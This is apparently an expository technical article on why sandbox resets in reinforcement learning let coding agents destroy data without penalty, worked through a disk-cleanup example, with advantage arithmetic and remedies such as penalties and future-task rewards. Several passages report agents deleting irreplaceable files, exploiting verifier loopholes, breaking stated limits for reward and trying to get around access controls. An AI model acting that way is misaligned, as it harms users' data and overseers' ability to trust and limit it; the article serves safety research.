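# Representing irreversible actions in training environments that are reset after every episode

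## How training episodes and sandbox resets work

Reinforcement learning trains a program through repeated attempts at tasks. Each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to train agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and operate other software until they finish a task. An agent trains inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. After each attempt, the training system performs a reset, which either discards the sandbox or restores it to its starting condition.

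Resets make it practical to train agents on realistic software. They also restore every file the agent deletes, so a loss that would be permanent on a real computer lasts only until the episode ends. Designers who want an agent to treat deletion as a serious loss therefore have to represent that loss in the training environment, and every way of doing so builds on how an ordinary training episode works.

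### A task and its vocabulary

Suppose a coding agent works for a small online shop. A developer is building a program when the disk fills up and the build stops. The developer asks the agent to free the 6 gigabytes that the build needs. The project folder holds 4 gigabytes of cached files from earlier builds, 3 gigabytes of old logs, and a 12-gigabyte file, customers.db, which is the only copy of the shop's customer database. The agent could free enough space by deleting the cache and the logs, or by deleting the database with a single command.

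The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next step. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability that the model gives response aₜ at turn t, given the history hₜ of everything up to that point. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. The sandbox executes the response as an action and returns output, and the next turn begins.

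An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fixed starting state to a final state. The record of what the agent did and saw in it is a rollout; many papers write "trajectory". Along the way the environment may pay out rewards, which are plain numbers, and their sum over the n turns of the episode is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; at γ = 1, all rewards count equally. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the expected return. The return sums rewards only through turn n, so it has no term for events after the episode.

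Rewards come from a verifier, a program or model that inspects the result. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system built at Huawei, defines a coding task as a problem statement, a prepared code repository and a verifier that issues one reward of 0 or 1 after the last turn. Without discounting, the return equals that reward.

An episode can span several conversations. Luo and colleagues train on shopping tasks that run over six sessions. The environment clears the transcript between sessions but keeps the files the agent has written for the whole episode.

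### One episode from start to finish

The episode begins when the training system starts a container. A container is a sandbox with its own files and programs that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. Its files come from an image, a stored template that nothing inside the container can alter. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company DeepSeek assembles these files in read-only layers, with the operating system at the bottom, the task's project folder above it, and then the tools. An empty writable layer on top stores every change. In the running example, customers.db would be in the project layer.

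The agent might then list the largest files in the folder, look inside some of them, delete a few and try the build. DSec keeps file edits, installed packages and running services from one command to the next, so a deletion lasts for the rest of the episode. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) contrasts this with older text-only tasks, in which a system could undo a step by removing it from the model's prompt. Editing the prompt can't restore a file deleted with `rm`. The layered file system records the deletion as a marker, known as a whiteout, in the writable layer. The whiteout hides customers.db from every program in the container, but the data remain unchanged in the read-only layer below.

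Episodes of this sort take minutes. Du and colleagues measured a mean of 920 seconds over 3,699 training trials with one agent program. The agent's own work took an average of 841 seconds, sandbox preparation took 22 and verification took 36. With the same program, the average number of turns grew from about 47 to 83 during training.

When the agent stops, the verifier runs, usually on the final state alone. *Veritas* (2026) has a language model write verifiers and instructs it to base them on the files and settings the agent left behind, without access to the agent's steps, and to require only what the task description requires. A verifier for the disk task that followed those instructions would check for a working build and perhaps for free space, but it would have no reason to check the database, which the developer's request doesn't mention. *Terminal-World* (2026), which also generates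 verifiers automatically, adds the rule that tests should cover what the agent creates and not what the environment provides. This rule prevents verifiers from giving credit for files that were already there, but it also discourages tests that check whether those files still exist.

Some systems grade the agent's work in a separate sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's sandbox service, describes a trainer that extracts the agent's source code changes as a patch and applies it in a second sandbox started from the same image. The tests run there, and the trainer then releases both sandboxes. Suppose an agent deleted the customer database while fixing a bug in the shop's code. If the database was not under version control, the patch would not include the deletion, and the database would still be intact in the grading sandbox.

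At the end of the episode, the training system discards the container and its writable layer, including the whiteout, so the next container from the same image has customers.db in it again. The rollout and its reward go to the learner, which computes new weights for the machines that generate the next rollouts.

### From rewards to new weights

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task almost any attempt earns it. Many current systems therefore run the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

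Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / (s + δ)

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. The small constant δ, which is 10⁻⁶ in LEGO-RL, prevents division by zero. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of four attempts at one mathematics question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which puts the right answers at about +1 and the wrong ones at about −1. The update then makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable, with a cap on how far a single step can move the policy.

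LEGO-RL uses groups of eight. If the build runs after six of eight attempts at the disk task, then m = 0.75 and s ≈ 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In one LEGO-RL run, such groups made up 44.7% of the total in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last. Du and colleagues also list as a limit of their system that one final reward cannot credit particular behaviours during a rollout, such as recovering from an error.

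### What a reset restores

Starting a new container is the most thorough of the common methods, and it is fast. Du and colleagues measured a median setup time of about one second with a ready-made image, compared with 36 seconds when the system had to build the environment on the spot. Other methods restore a running sandbox or return it to a snapshot, a stored copy of its files and sometimes of its running programs. In their paper on *Belayer*, a system for recovering from crashes during training, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare what these methods capture.

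| Method | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|
| New container from the image | Yes | Started afresh |
| Version-control reset (git) | In part | No |
| File-system snapshot | Yes | No |
| Process checkpoint | No | Yes |
| Joint snapshot of files and processes | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters most for the running example. Git, the standard version-control program, can restore only files that someone has committed to its history, and few developers commit a 12-gigabyte database. A training system that relied on git alone would leave customers.db missing for every later attempt. The partial resets in the next two rows cause subtler problems. Dong and colleagues point out that if a system rolls back the files but leaves a program running, that program still holds in memory the contents of files that are no longer on the disk.

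A reset returns the sandbox to whatever state its designers chose to save, which can be messy. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope with unfinished work, saves the machine as an earlier agent left it, including running processes, and starts each new rollout from an independent copy.

A reset restores only what is inside the sandbox. Zhou and colleagues say their system cannot recover remote services that the agent can write to or folders shared with the host machine. If an agent emptied a real cloud storage account from inside its container, starting a new container would not restore the files. Training systems therefore restrict network access, but some damage still spreads outside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues report an agent that searched every file on the system, opened a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent, trying to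 get around access controls, corrupted a file system so badly that it shut down. A third ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the log of its output grew to tens of gigabytes. Engineers have to handle such accidents separately from the ordinary reset.

### Why training systems reset

Verma observes that attempts at the same prompt share its difficulty, so subtracting the group mean in the advantage formula cancels that difficulty out. This works only if the attempts also start from the same state. If one agent had already cleared the build cache, the next would find free disk space and earn its reward for doing nothing.

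Yan and colleagues tested how much leftovers from earlier attempts affect grades when a service reuses its grading sandboxes. They ran 787 gradings under each of three arrangements and planted contamination in some of the sandboxes. With a plain reset, 64 verdicts were wrong, including all 60 that followed a planted contamination. No verdicts were wrong when the service compared each sandbox with a recorded baseline and then restored it or threw it away. The planted cases make the error rate far higher than it would be in ordinary use, but they show that a plain reset can let one attempt decide the grade of another.

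Scale is a more practical reason for resetting sandboxes. Dong and colleagues describe training steps that each start tens to a few hundred sandboxes from one prepared state, run them side by side and tear them down. At DeepSeek, a single job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million a day, with a peak of about 380,000 at once. Amazon's service created 3.13 million in two weeks of October 2026 for 122 training runs. No company could supply that many separately maintained computers, but identical copies of an image cost little.

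Sandboxes also keep the agent away from systems that people depend on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for practice environments on the grounds that production databases, live websites and financial services cannot tolerate an agent's exploration during training. An exploring agent tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a real shop's server some of those actions would delete the customer database.

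The last reason is the quality of the training data. An agent that broke its machine early on would spend every later attempt on a broken machine and would mostly learn about the breakage. Even rare faults can disrupt training. When Zhou and colleagues injected failures with a probability of 0.5%, the failures affected about 9% of rollouts and visibly disturbed the model's progress. In one rollout, the model mistook an injected out-of-memory error for a fault in the program it was repairing and tried to fix a memory problem that did not exist.

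### Three meanings of "irreversible"

An action is irreversible within the episode if the agent cannot undo its effects before the episode ends. Moving customers.db to another folder is reversible, but deleting it without a backup is not. Whether the agent can undo an action often depends on what the sandbox provides. In the sample session that Huang and colleagues print, the sandbox allows downloads from the public library of Python packages but blocks the one for JavaScript, so an agent could reinstall a deleted Python package but not a deleted JavaScript package. The training system may also be able to rewind the sandbox in the middle of an episode, as DeltaBox does in about two milliseconds, but the agent can use this to undo an action only if it has a command that triggers the rewind.

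An action can also be irreversible in the world that the sandbox imitates. If the real shop lost the only copy of its database, it would lose its customer records for good, and deployed agents deleted people's real files in 2026. An action can be irreversible within the episode but reversible in the real world, or the reverse. A company with nightly backups could recover a file that the agent in the sandbox cannot restore. Conversely, an agent could cancel a payment in a simulated bank by editing one row of a table, while the recipient of a real payment might already have spent the money.

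Finally, an action would be irreversible for the learner if it lowered what the same policy could achieve in all its later episodes. A robot that breaks its only arm during training has taken such an action, because it must make every later attempt without the arm. A language-model agent can't do this if its sandbox returns to the same state after every episode. If it deletes customers.db, the file is back when the next episode starts. The agent's weights carry over between episodes, but they change only through the rewards and rollouts that reach the learner.

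## Why a reset removes the cost of destroying data

A deleted file can affect training only if its absence changes a reward in the episode, and in the disk task it doesn't change any.

### The cost as a formula

Suppose the agent deletes customers.db at turn t of an episode that ends at turn T. Imagine a second copy of the sandbox that is identical at that moment except that the database is still there, and let the same policy continue in both copies. As far as training is concerned, the cost of the deletion is the expected fall in discounted reward between the two:

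Cₜ = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ ( E[rₖ | kept] − E[rₖ | deleted] ), summed over k = t, t + 1, …, T

Here rₖ is the reward at turn k and E denotes expected value. If every reward from turn t to turn T would be the same with or without the database, every term is zero and so is Cₜ. This is true even if the file was the only copy, and however much the shop would have paid to get it back.

The database affects the disk task only by taking up 12 gigabytes. While the build still lacks space, deleting the file makes success more likely, so Cₜ is negative. Once the agent has cleared the cache and the logs, Cₜ is zero, so it is never positive.

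### What verifiers leave out

This argument assumes that no check in the verifier would fail once the database was gone. Software engineers specify a correct result with a postcondition, which states what must change, and a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested how well two collections of agent tasks check each condition. AppWorld simulates everyday phone and web apps, and WorkArena consists of office tasks in a browser. Abrich took correct runs, planted an error in each and gave the results to the verifiers.

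AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. They passed six runs that did the work and then repeated part of it, for example by asking a coworker twice for the same share of a dinner bill. WorkArena's form verifier, when it ran once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had mentioned. Abrich designed the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't show how common such gaps are. The errors also added data rather than deleting it, and the tests for the dinner task did check that existing requests were still there. But three published training methods use AppWorld tasks that include the dinner task, and all three would give full reward to a run that made the duplicate request. Abrich observes that such a reward doesn't push a policy towards the error or correct a policy that already makes it.

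Whether deleting a database affects the reward also depends on where the tests run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, runs each task's tests in the sandbox where the agent worked, so a missing database can cause a test to fail if the test opens it. The Amazon service that Yan and colleagues describe grades only the agent's patch, so losing customers.db would not affect the reward.

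Agents do take actions of this kind. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case close to the disk task, in which a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files, two of them trash. An overeager agent also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production credentials, and still satisfies the request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for such outcomes. In the tests of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files at rates of up to 21.5% on file-management tasks, and checks of the finished task did not reveal these changes. Some agents that had to delete an irrelevant file never checked the dependencies between files and removed the wrong one.

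### Eight attempts at the disk task

As a made-up example, suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the build works, the training system subtracts 0.01 for each command to discourage wasted effort, and γ = 1. One attempt deletes customers.db with a single command and gets a return of 0.99. Another lists the largest files, looks inside customers.db, searches for a backup, deletes the cache and deletes the logs. Those five commands reduce its return to 0.95.

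Now take a group of eight attempts, four of each kind. The mean return is 0.97. Every return lies 0.02 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.02 as well. The group-relative advantages are

deletion: (0.99 − 0.97) / 0.02 = +1

checking first: (0.95 − 0.97) / 0.02 = −1

The update makes the deletion more probable and the check less probable. All eight attempts passed the verifier, so their rewards differ only because of the penalty for four extra commands.

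The table varies the reward rule while keeping four attempts of each kind.

| Reward rule | Mean return, deletion | Mean return, checking first | Mean advantage, deletion | Mean advantage, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per command | 0.99 | 0.95 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.001 per command | 0.999 | 0.995 | +1 | −1 |
| No step cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No step cost, one careful attempt fails | 1 | 0.75 | +0.38 | −0.38 |

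Shrinking the step cost to a tenth doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a general form of this result. If seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth has an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single success among seven failures. (This figure uses the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than those in the table.) *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise warns that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies very small differences between responses into values of order one.

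The division is a design choice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies it as the difference between group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the source of the advantage formula used here, and its variant Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Without the division, the deletion would have an advantage of +0.02 and the check −0.02. The update would still favour deletion, but only a fiftieth as strongly.

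Without a step cost, the eight attempts tie and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes adding artificial failures to such a group to extract a signal from it. Its formulas give each of the eight real attempts an advantage of about +0.33 when one failure is added, which would reinforce the deletion exactly as much as the check.

The last row includes no step penalty. Careful attempts take more turns, and training systems limit turns. Rufus-Air, for instance, ends a rollout when the agent has used all its allowed tool calls. If one careful attempt in four reaches such a limit before freeing enough space, deletion again has the higher average reward, and training favours it.

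### Longer episodes and higher discount factors

A longer episode adds terms to Cₜ, but each new term is zero unless its reward depends on the database. After deleting customers.db, the agent could spend another 500 turns improving the shop's website. If none of that work reads the customer records, Cₜ is still zero. Long tasks are more likely than short ones to need any given file, so they may help, but a designer can't rely on that.

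Raising the discount factor has the same limit, because it makes a large difference only when the later reward depends on the database. A reward 100 turns after the deletion has a weight of 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.90 at γ = 0.999.

Raising γ does have one benefit, because discounting favours speed. At γ = 0.99 and with no step cost, success on the first turn returns 1 and success on the fifth returns 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. In a group split evenly between the two, deletion would again have an advantage of +1. Setting γ to 1 removes that advantage, but only produces the tie in the third row of the table.

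### Estimating value beyond a time limit

Researchers who train simulated robots have long used episodes that end before all the consequences of an action have occurred. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a two-state example. The agent starts in state A, where waiting gives no reward. Jumping to state B gives a reward of 1, but the agent can't leave B and receives −1 on every later turn. In a ten-turn episode, jumping at once returns 1 − 9 = −8. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last turn, which returns 1 because the reset prevents the later penalties. In the same paper, a simulated one-legged robot that was given the time remaining learned to throw itself forward at the end of each episode to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

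Their remedy for tasks that should go on indefinitely is partial-episode bootstrapping. When a time limit interrupts an episode, the learner adds an estimate of the rewards that would have come later:

v(s) = E[ Gₜ + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v(s′) ]

where s is the state at turn t, Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from then until the limit, and v(s′) is the estimated value of the state s′ in which the limit interrupts the agent. With this correction, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

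The same correction does not account for the shop's losses after the episode, because v is an estimate learned from rewards, and in the disk task no reward ever follows from missing customer records. The robot's training data did contain the relevant rewards. It fell in many episodes before the limit, so the learner had seen what follows when the robot leans too far. In the disk task, the learned values of a machine with the database and an otherwise identical machine without it converge to the same number, so the added term cancels out of Cₜ. Pardo and colleagues say that the method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varied starting states so that the agent explores enough. Starting some episodes without the database would help only if those episodes also contained work that needed it.

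A language model that estimates values might start with a low estimate for a machine whose database is missing, because it has learned from text that such losses are serious. Training would then pull that estimate towards the observed rewards, which don't include the loss. The correction also doesn't fit the disk task well because it applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, whereas the agent in the disk task stops because it has finished. Group-relative methods compare complete returns and keep no value estimate that a correction could apply to.

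### An early experiment with a pushed box

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small environment built around this omission. The agent moves around a grid of at most ten cells by ten, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing one point per move. The grid returns to its starting layout for every new episode. A box stands in the agent's way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a position from which it cannot move the box back. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still return it to its original place.

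The reward does not depend on where the box ends up. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. This separation let the researchers measure damage that had no influence on training. In the formula, trapping the box subtracts nothing, and each extra move on the longer route subtracts one point.

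Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million moves per run. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward and to "disregard the reversibility of the box's position". The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm could discover the hidden score. They also argue that such faults don't correct themselves, because trapping the box doesn't lower an agent's reward and so gives it no reason to improve, as failing to find the goal would.

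### What a pretrained model already knows

The A2C and Rainbow agents started with no prior knowledge, but a language model starts reinforcement learning after training on text that includes many warnings about deleting databases, so it may already be careful without any penalty. This is consistent with the formula, which describes how training changes a policy. If the policy always checks first, training has no deletions to reinforce.

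In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how often a behaviour must occur before training amplifies it. They trained a small model on mathematics problems graded by language models, some of which accepted worthless answers such as a lone bracket. For each type of worthless answer, they computed its exposure, the expected number of such answers the grader would reward per training step. In all 12 main runs in which the model came to exploit the grader, it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. No type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in those runs. The model naturally gave worthless answers so rarely that the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data to see any exploitation.

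Each training step in that study used 256 responses. If the same threshold applied to the disk task, and the verifier accepted every deletion, the policy would have to delete the database in about 0.75% of attempts before training made deletion more common. A different model or task could easily have a different threshold. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In an equivalent disk task, clearing the cache and logs would not free enough space, and the safe solution would be difficult.

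When deletion and checking earn the same reward, the policy tends to keep doing whichever it already does more often. Suppose a group has two failures, five careful successes and one success that used deletion. Each success has the same advantage of +0.58, but the update reinforces careful behaviour five times and deletion once. A policy that starts out careful would probably stay that way.

Caution is much less likely to survive training when it lowers the reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks whose instructions set a limit, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. Breaking the limit let the model do more work, and the reward counted only the work. Before training, the model broke the limit and earned more than any compliant attempt could in 12.5% of 48 test attempts. After training, it did so in 70.8%. It also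 broke limits on tasks where the original model had not. In another experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict between the limit and the reward, yet the violation rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

The model had the rule in its instructions every time, so stating the rule did not stop the model from unlearning it. Shen designed the tasks so that violations would be rewarded, and the violations were excess requests rather than deletions. Shen also acknowledges that larger models may start out safer. The experiment is mainly evidence for the direction of the effect.

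Evidence from a much larger model is mixed. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected transcripts of the model misbehaving, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the fully trained model continue from there. The fully trained model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but it took destructive actions modestly less often. The comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so it cannot isolate the effect of task rewards. In some cases Anthropic traced a bad behaviour to training data that had reinforced something closely related. It also found that an earlier version of the model took destructive actions less often when it deliberated first, and a penalty for every step or word would discourage that deliberation.

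Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken safe behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents training with verifiable rewards as a way to improve reasoning without degrading safety guardrails. The formula would predict this if the guardrails did not compete with the reward. By contrast, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments with known loopholes. The model became willing to do serious harm for reward within an episode, though they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode.

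### Making the cost positive

In the worked example, checking first lowers the return by 0.04. For checking to be the better choice, a designer has to penalize the loss of the database by more than that.

A developer can make deleting the database lower the agent's return by adding a reward that depends on the database before the episode ends. Suppose the developer sometimes follows the disk request with a question about last month's customers, and a correct answer earns an additional reward of 1. An agent that has deleted the database can't answer. If we ignore the commands needed to answer, checking before deleting has the higher expected return when the question comes up in more than 4% of episodes and the agent can't predict which ones. A simulated user who notices the loss and objects has a similar effect if the objection lowers a reward before the episode ends.

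Alternatively, the designer can extend returns past T by carrying the files over unchanged from one episode to the next and counting rewards from later episodes towards the earlier deletion. Both changes are necessary. If the files persist but each return still stops at T, the missing database lowers the rewards of later episodes but not the return for the deletion.

The designer can also include the loss in the reward by subtracting a penalty λ when the database is missing. Shen derives that λ must exceed the best reward available with a violation minus the best reward available without one, which is 0.04 in the disk task. With λ = 0.03, deleting the database still returns 0.96, against 0.95 for keeping it, and retains its advantage of +1. With λ = 0.05, deletion returns 0.94, so keeping the database gets the +1 advantage instead.

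Shen tested a penalty of 1 for any violation of the stated limits. With the penalty, the original model's rate of profitable violations fell from 12.5% to zero, and its rate of all violations fell from 27.1% to 8.3%. The model also did slightly more useful work within the limits. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the limits, it only partly reversed what the model had learned.

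A penalty works only if the verifier can detect the loss. Abrich added one check per type of task to AppWorld's verifier. The checks rejected all six duplicates and passed every correct run, but a person had to foresee each error and write the check for it. Reachability penalties and the future-task method are meant to avoid that work. The first measures which states the agent can no longer reach, and the second measures which later tasks it can no longer do.

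## Later subtasks that need what the agent might destroy

A dependent subtask is a later task in the same episode that the agent can do only if something it could have destroyed still exists. Suppose the developer follows the disk request, once the build works, by asking for a report on last month's customers. The sandbox doesn't reset between the two requests, so an agent that deleted the database has nothing to query.

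The designer doesn't need a separate check for the database, because the report's tests fail if the agent deleted it, emptied it, or overwrote it with sample data. A check that the file exists would catch only the deletion.

### When caution pays

Let q be the chance that a dependent subtask follows, R its reward, and c the return that the agent gives up by checking before it deletes. Caution earns an extra qR on average and costs c, so it has the higher expected return when

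qR > c

In the disk task, c = 0.04, so q must exceed 4% when R = 1 but only 1% when R = 4.

This condition assumes that the agent always completes the report if the database exists and never does otherwise. If it succeeds with probability p₁ when the data are intact and p₀ when they are gone, the condition becomes

q(p₁ − p₀)R > c

If the agent gets the report right only half the time even with the database, q must be above 8%. If the agent can guess the answer, or noted it down before deleting the file, p₀ is higher, which raises the threshold.

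### How normalization can raise the threshold to 50%

The condition compares expected returns, but group-relative training uses advantages. If the follow-up request is part of the task's definition, either all eight attempts in a group receive it or none do. Take a group in which four attempts delete the database and four check first:

| Follow-up | Return, deletion | Return, checking first | Advantage of checking, with division | Advantage of checking, without division |
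|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report request | 0.99 | 1.95 | +1 | +0.48 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | −1 | −0.02 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so a group in which checking gained 0.96 affects the policy as strongly as a group in which it lost 0.04. Averaged over many groups, the advantage of checking is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive only if q exceeds 50%. Without the division, the average is 0.48q − 0.02(1 − q) = 0.5q − 0.02, which is positive when q exceeds 4%, as the original condition requires. An uneven split between the two behaviours changes the size of the advantages but not the 50% threshold. Raising R doesn't help, because a reward of 100 for the report would still give an advantage of +1.

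These figures are an illustration based on made-up returns, but research on the same formula supports them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two attempts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied a closely related problem. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and scored every answer to a question against the same random outcome. In simulated data, the version with division learned to answer with the lowest available probability whenever the true probability was below 50%, and with the highest whenever it was above. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results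 of gene experiments, dropping the division reduced the gap from 0.292 to 0.036.

Dropping the division can cause other problems. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call software tools from two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct formatting. It produced the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although the accuracy of its calls was nearly the same. A designer who adds a large reward for the report and drops the division should therefore check that the model still learns from smaller rewards. Standardized advantages are also still used, for example in the recipe that *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes for training a coding agent on 1,700 tasks.

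The designer can also lower the threshold by removing the step penalty. Attempts in a group without the report request then all receive the same reward and contribute nothing to the update, so any q above zero favours checking, provided that caution does not lower the reward in any other way. Another option is to decide separately for each attempt whether the request follows, which by the same arithmetic lowers the threshold to about 26% in an evenly split group of eight. However, the attempts in a group then differ by luck as well as by behaviour, which makes the comparison between them noisier.

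### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The idea of protecting the environment for the sake of later tasks is older than language-model agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. Their method adds an auxiliary reward to the reward for the current task:

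r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Here s is the current state and F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each future task is to reach a goal state, and its value Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach that goal from s. If the agent can no longer reach the goal, Vᵢ(s) is zero. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because the researchers treat γ as the chance that the current task continues after each step. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks, and the researchers chose the highest β that still let the agent complete the current task.

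Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.99 and ten future tasks are equally likely at the shop. Three of them need the database and take five steps each. Deleting the database then lowers the auxiliary reward at the end of the task by 3 × 0.1 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.29, which is seven times the reward the agent loses by checking.

Krakovna and colleagues estimate this sum by simulating future tasks that the agent never performs. A sandbox for a language-model agent can instead run one randomly chosen follow-up task. Over many episodes, the rewards average out to a similar sum, but they depend on how well the agent does the task rather than how well the best policy could do it.

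### Interference with changes the agent didn't cause

An agent that earns reward for keeping future tasks possible also has a reason to stop people and other programs from making them impossible. Suppose the shop runs a nightly job that erases the records of customers who have closed their accounts. Some possible future tasks would need those records, so the agent could raise its auxiliary reward by disabling the job.

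Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this happens in an environment with two states. If the agent does nothing, the environment moves from the first state to the second and can't return. The agent can interfere by keeping it in the first state, where both states remain reachable. Interfering has the higher auxiliary return whenever F(first) > (1 − γ)F(second). At γ = 0.99, this holds unless tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the first.

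Their solution is a baseline policy, which represents what would happen by default, such as the agent doing nothing. The method runs this policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken, and calls the resulting state s′. The value of a future task becomes the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed from s or from s′, whichever is larger. If the goal would have been out of reach by default, the task's value is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by protecting it. The researchers prove that in environments without randomness, no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

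The baseline has to run from the start of the episode because some damage is delayed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent leaves a house with the door open, and the wind then knocks over a vase. If the baseline started from the previous step instead, the broken vase would count as the default outcome once the door was open, and the agent would have no reason to close the door.

They tested the method in small grid environments. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent interferes if it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, which comes from Leike and colleagues, the agent can push a box into a corner. In Soko-coin, the agent can trap boxes while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode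 for the others.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
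| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the starting state worked only in Vase, where the agent could reach the goal without any irreversible action. In Soko-coin, a collected coin never comes back, so the agent lost that reward as soon as it collected the coin and then had no reason to spare the boxes. The disk task has the same problem, because the agent must delete something to free space. Considering future tasks distinguishes losing the boxes from losing the coin, because many of those tasks need the boxes.

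The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network that replaced it still caused about one side effect per episode, down from three. These grids are tiny compared with a computer's file system, where nobody can list every goal state.

The researchers leave open how to choose a baseline policy where doing nothing has no clear meaning. This is easier in a sandbox, because the designer can start a second container, leave it idle for the length of an episode, and keep only the follow-up tasks that a reference solution can complete there. At the shop, this would rule out follow-up tasks that need records the nightly job erases.

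### Coding environments with successive tasks

Several benchmarks run successive tasks on code that the agent itself wrote or changed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) rebuilds parts of the history of seven software projects as graphs of dependent development goals. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) keeps one container and one conversation for 5 to 15 rounds, tests every requirement still in force after each round, and stops at the first failure. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) lets the agent continue from broken code without telling it that a stage has failed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) keeps only the working folder between stages, so the agent must continue from its code without the earlier conversation.

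| Benchmark | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone (Deng and colleagues) | 98 goals in 7 projects | Scores above 80% on separate goals, at most 38% in sequence |
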